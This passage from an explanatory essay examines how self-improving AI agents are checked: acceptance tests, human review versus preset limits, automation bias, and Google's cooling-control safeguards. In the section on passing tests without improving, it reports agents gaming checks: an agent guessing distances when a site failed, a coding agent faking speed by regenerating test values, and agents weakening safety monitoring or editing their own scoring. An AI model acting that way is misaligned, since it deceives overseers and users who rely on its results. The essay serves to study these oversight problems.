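The rejected skill has the higher score, but it makes the agent fail questions about older readings that it used to answer correctly. The accepted skill still causes one regression, so the skill writer gets one chance to narrow the skill. GRASP uses the narrower version only if it scores higher and stays within the cap.

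The cap offers limited protection because it counts regressions without tracking which tasks regress, so an edit can break a working task if it also repairs another. The test also includes only 18 working tasks, so an edit that would break 5% of working tasks has about a 40% chance of breaking none of those 18.

### Results with and without the test

Moll and colleagues tested GRASP on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in simulated hospital records. They kept 64 tasks for a final test and held two entire task types out of training. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed correctly.

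| Model | Familiar task types, no skills | Familiar task types, GRASP | New task types, no skills | New task types, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.6 | 88.8 | 8.7 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47.7 | 70.0 | 3.1 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 54.2 | 71.4 | 18.1 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.5 | 84.9 | 0.3 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.1 | 85.4 | 1.7 | 80.6 |

The best of five other self-improvement methods reached 67.8% on familiar task types with gpt-oss-120b. Moll and colleagues then removed parts of GRASP to find out which ones mattered:

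| Version of GRASP, with gpt-oss-120b | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 88.8% |
| No cap on regressions | 81.8% |
| Tested only on tasks the agent had failed | 80.2% |
| Can add skills but not change or remove them | 80.2% |
| One proposal per batch, with the test | 73.4% |
| Four proposals per batch, all applied without a test | 63.5% |
| One proposal per batch, applied without a test | 40.1% |

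With one untested proposal per batch, the agent did no better than with no skills at all (40.6%), but four untested proposals per batch raised the score to 63.5%. Testing the proposals added another 25 points. When GRASP ran every test but ignored the scores in choosing an edit, the agent completed only 67% to 71% of tasks, so the extra computing that the test requires does not explain the whole gain.

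Adding the same test to the five other methods improved all of them by 1.6 to 15 points on familiar task types, but none on new ones. Most of those methods accumulate notes, whereas GRASP can rewrite or delete a skill that is too specific. Moll and colleagues think this is why GRASP's skills carry over to new task types.

On MedAgentBench-v2, which has harder tasks, the results were mixed. The score for gpt-oss-120b rose from 61.1% to 76.9%, but GPT-4.1 did not improve. DeepSeek V4 Flash's average score on new task types fell from 83.6% to 67.0%, though its runs varied widely. All its skills had passed the regression test, but the test contained no tasks of those types.

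Both benchmarks check whether the agent handled the records correctly, not whether patients would benefit. Moll and colleagues say that clinical use would require a clinician to review each skill, which would turn GRASP into a system with human approval.

### Trying to refute a lesson before storing it

GRASP draws its test tasks from the agent's past work, which may not include cases where a new skill does harm. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, a method that deliberately looks for such cases. The method was motivated by a preliminary study in which agents wrote down a lesson after each task. Many lessons helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar.

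The method turns each lesson into a claim that software can check. Suppose an agent has booked a round trip but left out the return date. The lesson would have four parts:

- **Condition:** the user asks for a round trip and gives both dates.
- **Change:** select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching.
- **Expected effect:** the search includes both dates.
- **Check:** software inspects the booking database.

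The agent then tries the lesson temporarily on three groups of tasks. The lesson should help with the first eight, and the agent can already do the next 16. The last 16 are chosen to try to refute the lesson. They lie at the edge of its condition, fall just outside it, or superficially resemble tasks that meet it. For the booking lesson, these might include a one-way flight and a trip that continues to a third city.

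The agent stores the lesson only if it meets three thresholds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain on tasks where the lesson should help must be at least 0.03, and the average loss on tasks the agent can already do must be at most 0.01. The lesson may also fail at most 5% of the attempts to refute it, so a single failure in 16 attempts (6.25%) blocks it. If the lesson is useful and its failures have something in common, the system narrows the condition once and tests again.

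Passing all 16 attempts doesn't establish that the true failure rate is below 5%. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take 59 randomly chosen tasks without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter rule that allows for this uncertainty, but their standard rule uses the raw rates. But the 16 tasks are deliberately difficult, so a lesson that passes them should fail less often in ordinary work.

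In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. Another 101 had helped enough with similar tasks, but the system rejected them because they failed an average of 23% of the attempts to refute them or damaged existing abilities. A test of helpfulness alone would have accepted nearly all of these 101.

With the full method, 3.6% of stored lessons proved harmful, later causing safety violations or wrong behavior on further test tasks. The rate was 10.6% without the attempts to refute lessons and 7.9% for the best competing method. Tang and colleagues' rates by subject are mostly higher than 3.6%. They range from 1.9% for school mathematics to 13.1% for long conversations, so the method probably protects some uses much better than others.

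Even if only 3.6% of stored lessons are harmful, an agent that stores 1,000 will have about 36 harmful ones. The system therefore keeps checking lessons as it uses them and stops using any that violate their expected effect too often. When Tang and colleagues turned this monitoring off, the rate of violations after storage rose from 3.1% to 10.6%.

### Records too long for people to read

*AUTOMEM* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can't do this kind of review for long tasks. Its agents play computer games and keep notes in files. A game of NetHack, in which the player explores a dungeon, can last 100,000 steps. If the agent fails to note a location at step 50, it may not get lost until step 800, so a reviewer has to read back through hundreds of steps to find the mistake. The paper doesn't measure review time, but at five seconds per step, reviewing a 100,000-step game would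 take about 139 hours.

In AutoMem, a stronger language model reads the complete records and rewrites the agent's code, instructions and note-taking format. The new version then plays games from the same fixed starting points as the old one, and AutoMem keeps it only if the average score improves. In NetHack, the agent's map file was filling up with thousands of duplicate entries, so the stronger model changed the format to make each new note about a location replace the old one.

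After several such revisions, average progress rose from 25.0% to 47.3% in Crafter, a survival game, and from 0.4% to 1.6% in NetHack.

The length of the records is a good reason to have software find the mistakes, but a weaker reason to let it approve the fix. A person can read "replace the old note about a location" in a few seconds and compare the scores before and after, much as Diviner's owners do. That person would have to rely on the diagnosis, but AutoMem does too, apart from the evidence of the replayed games. The average score is also a looser standard than GRASP's. It can rise even if the agent gets worse at some games, and a useless revision can raise it by luck.

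### Luck, task order and vague goals

Results in this research depend a good deal on luck. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated experiments on two earlier methods for agents that use websites. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful tasks, and ReasoningBank saves lessons from both successes and failures, but neither method tests what it saves.

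Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times with the same setup. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs for agents with memory than for an agent without it. On 180 tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank, a memory system. Chance successes and failures early in a run affect which lessons the agent saves, and those lessons affect its later tasks.

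The order of the tasks mattered more. In the standard order, roughly from easy to hard, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points on WebArena, a widely used set of web tasks. That gain could easily be chance (P = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, it lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. Users don't sort their requests by difficulty, so the shuffled order is probably closer to real use.

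Vague goals led the agent to save bad lessons. In one task on a shopping site, it had to "show me something" that could relieve teeth grinding. The expected answer was a product such as a mouth guard, but the agent advised seeing a dentist. It then saved a lesson about gathering a patient's details before giving medical guidance, which was useless for shopping. Ye and colleagues tried giving the lesson writer the scoring criteria, error messages from the website and clearer instructions. This recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, but the agent still did worse than it did without memory.

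A test would probably have rejected the lesson about patients, so these results don't show that GRASP or Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution would fail. But the same three problems can affect the tests.

The skill writer proposes about 40 edits in ten batches. If all were useless and each had a 5% chance of passing GRASP's test by luck, about two would pass. GRASP reduces this risk by choosing the best of several edits, and the edits it accepted typically had a net gain of three tasks, well above the minimum. Its results still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 6 points for the complete version and 23 points for a version with one tested proposal per batch.

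Task order matters for any system that takes its test cases from its own past work. If the early tasks are easy, the early test is easy too, and the agent may accept skills that would fail on harder tasks.

Tests don't correct vague goals either, because they measure success against the answer key. Ye and colleagues found that scoring errors in the benchmarks marked correct work as wrong, and that the agent then saved spurious lessons. A test with the same faulty scoring could reject a good lesson and accept one that led the agent to give the wrong answer.

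### When the update changes the weights

People can at least read the skills and lessons in these systems. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which a language model instead learns by changing its own weights. To learn from a passage of text, the model writes a list of statements that follow from it, called a self-edit, and trains on them. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

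The model also learns to write better self-edits. It tries several for the same passage, and SEAL rewards the one that produces the most accurate updated model. This raised the share of correct answers from 33.5% to 47.0%. The model's own training text worked better than text written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

A person could review a self-edit before the model trains on it, but the training may have side effects even if every statement in the edit is true. Usama and Qadir's models, for example, learned to favor option C. Nobody could detect such a change by reading the weights.

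Tests therefore have to detect every side effect that a reader might have noticed in a written rule. SEAL's own test isn't designed for this, because its questions cover only the new passage. *STABLE* (2025) points out that SEAL has no check on catastrophic forgetting, which can build up over a series of edits. It adds an acceptance test that blocks or scales down any edit that would cause forgetting beyond set limits. This test is similar to GRASP's cap on regressions but much harder to do well, because a general language model may lose any of the millions of facts it knows, and a test can sample only a few of them. A hospital-records agent has a limited set of jobs to check.

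Bad weight updates are also harder to undo than bad skills. Someone can delete one bad skill and keep the rest. If the fifth of ten weight updates is bad, the simplest remedy is to restore the version from before it, which also discards the five good updates that followed. Training again on those five would start from different weights, so each would need a new test. Zweiger and colleagues had a related problem with SEAL's rewards, which became outdated as the model changed, so they calculated new ones with the current model each time.

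Training only part of a system can limit the damage from a bad update. In its second stage, AutoMem trains a separate copy of its model to manage the notes and leaves the copy that chooses the moves unchanged. Average progress in the game Crafter rose from 47.3% to 51.4%, which is within the margin of error. Bad training could still make the notes worse for the copy that relies on them, but it couldn't make that copy forget how to play.

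### Passing the test without improving

An agent can also learn to pass a test without getting better at its work. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with a map website, the agent was supposed to look up travel distances, but the site sometimes failed to load. The agent then estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest line between two points on a globe. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method as a good strategy and used it more and more.

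An acceptance test might have approved this lesson. If the site was down for many of the test tasks, guessing would have scored higher than giving up and caused no regressions. The agent's score would have risen even though it was no better at using the map, and a driver would have received the wrong distance.

A system can also pass an automatic test by memorizing answers. GRASP's skill writer has access to the correct answers to the training tasks, so Moll and colleagues searched all 106 skill libraries from their experiments for copied answers. They found 30 specific values from training tasks, all in examples, and no sign that the skills contained answers to the final test. The large gains on new task types also suggest real learning, since memorized answers wouldn't help there.

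The problem is more serious for agents that write software, because they may be able to change the code around them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code, and assumes that a higher benchmark score means a more capable agent. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

The usual view is that an agent must not be able to edit its own tests or limits, as Lenat concluded after EURISKO's heuristics interfered with its scoring. For an agent with a skill library, this applies to the test tasks, the correct answers, the scoring code, the pass marks, the log of results and the step that puts a new skill into use. If the agent can write directly to the folder its skills load from, it can skip the test.

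The rest of the system can stay open to change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves.

Keeping the test out of the agent's reach prevents tampering but doesn't fix a poor test. The agent that guessed distances, for example, never changed the scoring. Repeated use also weakens a protected test. GRASP goes through the same 96 training tasks five times, so a task in one acceptance test may have prompted a skill in an earlier round. Moll and colleagues used 80 other tasks to choose the best version of the library and ran the final test only once. A company whose agent never stops learning would have to repeat its final test, so it would need a steady supply of new tasks with known answers.

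Some work has no such answers. Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution leaves out any task that software can't check. When Tang and colleagues let a language model judge the lessons instead, the share of stored lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 9.4%. GRASP improved results by 21 points in a simulated web shop and 28 points in a simulated household, where tasks repeat and success is easy to verify, but by less than a point in open-ended work on a computer's operating system.

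Someone also has to keep the test up to date. If a hospital changes the format of its drug orders, a test based on the old format will count correct orders as regressions and reject the skills the agent now needs. The agent might notice the problem first, but if it could correct the test itself, it could also remove any case it found hard to pass. A person therefore has to approve changes to the test, even when nobody approves the skills.

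## The cost of review and the cost of limits

Replacing reviewers with an automatic test saves time but lets in some bad updates that a person would have stopped. A simple model can show which effect is larger in a given case.

### A model of the trade-off

Suppose a system produces n candidate updates a day, and a share p of them are harmful. A good update is worth b dollars a day and stays useful for T days. A bad one costs d dollars a day until someone detects it and rolls it back, which takes D days.

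With human approval, each review costs c dollars of staff time, each update waits W days, and the reviewer catches a share s of the bad ones. The expected value of one day's updates is:

n × [(1 − p) × b × (T − W) − p × (1 − s) × d × D − c]

With preset limits, nobody reviews the updates and none of them wait. But only a share g of the good updates fit within the limits, and a bad update can cost up to m dollars a day, the largest damage the limits allow. If every bad update does that much damage, the expected value is:

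n × [(1 − p) × g × b × T − p × m × D]

To illustrate both outcomes, suppose the bank's fraud filter proposes new rules, like the April one about night-time payments, and also adjusts separate thresholds for many types of customer. The numbers are invented.

| | New rules | Threshold changes |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per day (n) | 2 | 40 |
| Share that are harmful (p) | 20% | 10% |
| Daily benefit of a good update (b) | $300 | $20 |
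| Useful life (T) | 90 days | 5 days |
| Daily damage of a bad update (d) | $20,000 | $200 |
| Time to detect and roll back (D) | 10 days | 1 day |
| Cost of a review (c) | $100 | $15 |
| Wait for approval (W) | 3 days | 2 days |
| Share of bad updates the reviewer catches (s) | 60% | 60% |
| Share of good updates within the limits (g) | 80% | 90% |
| Largest daily damage within the limits (m) | $15,000 | $60 |
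| Value of a day's updates with approval | $9,560 | $1,240 |
| Value of a day's updates with limits | −$25,440 | $3,000 |

Human approval is better for new rules. With approval, each proposed rule earns the bank an expected $20,880 (80% × $300 × 87 days), minus $16,000 for bad rules the reviewer misses and $100 for the review, which leaves $4,780. The limits barely reduce the damage a bad rule can do, so the bank would lose money without a reviewer.

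For threshold changes, preset limits are better than human approval. The two-day wait for approval uses up 40% of a change's useful life, which costs more than all the damage a reviewer could prevent. Approval would be worth only $1,560 even if the reviewer caught every bad change.

The catch rate matters most for new rules. If the reviewer caught fewer than about 48% of the bad ones, the bank would do better to reject every new rule without reading it. Acceptance tests, such as GRASP's cap on regressions, lower p, which leaves less for a reviewer to catch.

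### When updates arrive faster than people can review them

The formula for approval holds only if reviewers keep up. Reviewing 40 threshold changes a day at ten minutes each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. An analyst with six hours to spare can review only 36, so the backlog grows by four a day and the wait by a ninth of a day. After 27 days, the wait has risen from two days to five. A threshold change is then out of date by the time it takes effect, so the bank is paying for reviews that achieve nothing.

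Waits can become long even before reviewers reach their capacity, because updates arrive unevenly and some take longer to review. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times, the average wait is nine times the average review time when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and 99 times when the reviewer is busy 99% of the time. *Queue & AI* (2026) also includes missed errors, which come back later as extra work, a few of them taking very long to fix. AI can therefore reduce the average time people spend on a task while making tasks wait longer.

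Reviewers who work faster to clear a backlog catch fewer errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that exists. For a reviewer who catches 60% of bad updates in ten minutes, κ is about 11. In five minutes, the same reviewer would catch about 37%. If the filter produced 400 changes a day, the analyst would have 54 seconds for each and catch 8% of the bad ones.

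A hurried reviewer can look productive while losing the organization time. In one of Lijo's examples, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task, but the organization loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about 7 minutes.

### How many errors people catch

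The 60% catch rate in the bank examples is probably optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors, including 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest. At a 44% catch rate, the bank would lose $3,240 a day on new rules even with a reviewer. The experts also objected to 10% of the correct ratings, and the bank examples don't include the cost of rejecting good updates.

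Reviewers also catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong part of a table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the task's definitions. A reviewer judging a new fraud rule faces this harder kind of problem.

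These experiments contained many more errors than a good system makes, and people are worse at finding errors when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells. If reviewers of updates behave similarly, s falls as p falls, so they catch a smaller share of bad updates as the system improves.

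Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In the same experiment, the majority verdict of seven people missed more cancerous cells than a single person did, because most individuals were already wrong. A company could instead block an update if any reviewer objects. Three reviewers who each catch 49% of bad updates would together catch 87% if their errors were independent. In practice their errors would probably overlap, so they would catch fewer, and the rule would also block more good updates.

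A run of correct recommendations may make people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% correctly when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

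All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that good start contributed. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of a good start by making the first three suggestions all correct for half of their workers and all wrong for the other half. They found no meaningful difference in how well the two groups checked the rest, though three suggestions may be too few to build trust. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom stopped checking closely once a system had done well for a while.

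Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. People readily noticed the agent's mistakes when they caused a visible failure. When the code was wrong but passed the available checks, people often missed the mistake and were still highly confident. A test that exposes a fault may therefore help a reviewer more than an instruction to be careful.

The evidence on workload is less clear. Interviewees checked less when they were in a hurry. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study rejected fewer suggestions when they also had to supply the right figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result in its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. But the workers also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer.

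More research by the reviewer doesn't always help either. In one of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people knew that an AI system was usually right and searched online for evidence about its answers. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Experts doing their usual work may be more reliable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies that gave experts realistic tasks from their own field. Much of the evidence for the bias came from online workers with no stake in the result.

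Still, expertise doesn't fully protect people from errors in AI advice. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice had errors planted in three cases scored 14 points lower, after adjustment, than those whose advice had no planted errors.

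*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy with 72 physicians. Those who saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than the others. Three other language models produced the ratings, so part of the improvement may be due to a second automatic check.

### Harm that the formulas leave out

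Both formulas treat updates as independent, but rules can conflict, as the coding team's did. If the bank adds two rules a day and each is useful for 90 days, it could have 180 new rules in force at once, or 16,110 pairs. If one pair in 5,000 conflicts, that is about three conflicts. Doubling the number of rules would double their benefits but roughly quadruple the conflicts.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also describes "contamination", the reuse of stored errors, which was a problem in NELL, and cascades, in which one error affects several later steps. The bank therefore also needs to test all its rules together, and may need to cap how many are in force.

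The formulas also hold only if a rollback ends the damage. If a bad threshold lets thieves send money abroad, restoring the old threshold doesn't bring the money back. Suppose one in every 1,000 bad threshold changes causes a permanent loss of $1 million. That adds an expected $100 to the cost of every automatic change, and the bank's gain of $3,000 a day becomes a loss of $1,000. With approval, the bank would still lose $360 a day, because reviewers miss 40% of the bad changes. Faster detection wouldn't help in either case. The bank would have to limit the size of the loss, for instance by capping the amount the filter can release without a check.

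The largest damage the limits allow, m, is also only an estimate. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, point out that software can pass every test and still do harm, because written requirements leave out some of what people want and tests leave out some real conditions. In their example, a coding agent asked to speed up a data store made it six times faster by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. The store passed every correctness test, but nobody had thought to require that it keep its users' data. They recommend using failures after release to revise the requirements and tests, while people keep authority over high-stakes judgments.

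### Combining approval and limits

The bank can use different arrangements for different kinds of update. If a person approves new rules while threshold changes take effect automatically within limits, the day's updates are worth $12,560, compared with $10,800 if a person approved everything and a loss of $22,440 if the bank relied on limits alone. The bank could also send threshold changes outside the limits to a person, so that it doesn't lose the good ones.

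*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar division for the actions of AI agents. Automatic policies handle low-risk, reversible actions, while a person reviews actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, or that the system has low confidence in. Each reviewer has a maximum workload. If the queue exceeds it, the organization must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

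Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, suggest also considering how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible. In their example, an AI system checks the paint on familiar car parts by itself, but a person checks its decisions when a new part arrives. They propose occasionally giving people tasks the system could do alone, so that people keep the skills they need to step in.

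The savings depend on how well a system picks the cases for review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Random audits check some of the updates that nobody would otherwise review. Examining two randomly chosen threshold changes a day would take the bank's analyst 20 minutes instead of nearly seven hours. The analyst would miss most of the bad changes but could estimate how common they are and notice if their share increased.

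The bank can test its reviewers by planting known bad updates in their queue, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests for the output of AI agents. An approval rate, such as the 98.9% for the hospital insulin program, can't replace this test. Planted cases can also keep reviewers alert. In a second experiment by Epping and colleagues, people received feedback on some of the blood cells they judged. When half of those cells were cancerous instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the cells they judged without feedback, but raised more false alarms. A planted update must stay out of use even if the reviewer approves it.

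With delayed release, an update takes effect after a fixed time unless someone objects. In the meantime, the bank can run it on live payments without acting on the results. For new rules that have passed review, a three-day trial run would cost about $720 in lost benefits per proposed rule. If the trial caught one in ten of the bad rules that reviewers had missed, it would save $1,600. For threshold changes, a one-day delay would cost about $16 per change and prevent at most $6 of damage.

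A bank may also widen its limits after a long record of good results. Lijo puts the number of consecutive clean audits needed at about three divided by the highest acceptable error rate, or about 300 for a rate of 1%. If the analyst audited every update, reaching 300 would take about eight days for threshold changes and five months for new rules. The record also covers only the kind of update that produced it. Good results between $4,000 and $6,000 are weak evidence for how a threshold of $9,000 would perform, so the bank should widen the range in small steps and test each one.

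### Google's data-center cooling

Google moved from human approval to preset limits when it used AI to cool its data centers. In 2016 its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Some of the system's neural networks predicted energy efficiency, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation would stay within operating limits (Evans and Gao, 2016, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*). In tests at a live data center, the system reduced the energy used for cooling by 40%.

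Data centre operators vetted an AI system's recommendations and carried them out themselves. They learned some useful practices this way, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could save as much energy without manual work.

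By 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly. It chose new actions every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Reviewing each choice for two minutes would have taken an operator 9.6 hours a day.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The system discards actions whose effects it can't predict with confidence. It checks the remaining actions against safety limits the operators defined, and the data center's own control system checks them again against a separate set. The AI system in the cloud stays in constant communication with the equipment, and the limits are continuously monitored. If one is violated, the system switches automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Operators can take over at any time, and conventional control rules serve as a backup. This backup is more dependable than the F-15's would have been after real damage, because the rules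 can still run the equipment.

The energy savings grew from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data, but they compare the results with the period before AI control, so other changes at the data centers may have contributed. The figures also can't be used to tell whether direct control saved more than recommendations did, because the 40% reduction in 2016 came from tests at one site, whereas the 30% is an average under a different measure of efficiency. Google had also kept the 2018 limits narrow, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen them as the technology matured.

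In 2016, the operators approved individual actions, such as running another cooling tower that afternoon, rather than rules. Neither account mentions anyone approving what the networks had learned from new data. When Google dropped the approval step, it therefore removed a check on individual actions, each of which the system would re-evaluate five minutes later anyway.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project that dealt with the learning more explicitly. The team adapted the system for a university and a commercial building, in partnership with the equipment maker Trane. The networks retrained every day on all the data so far. The decision to deploy a new model depended mainly on an automatic test, which compared the model's predictions with a few dozen relationships that the engineers expected.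 For example, they expected that running too many chillers when little cooling is needed would waste energy.

Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the AI system and Trane's conventional controller for three months at each site, which is a fairer comparison than the one with past performance. The AI system used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

Setting the limits was hard because building managers, who could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, had never had to list every limit in advance. The final list had 59 limits on what the system could do and 24 on conditions such as temperature. Some limits conflicted, which at times left the system with no permitted action. Others prohibited actions that the conventional controller was already taking. The engineers found these limits by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and relaxed them with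 Trane's experts.
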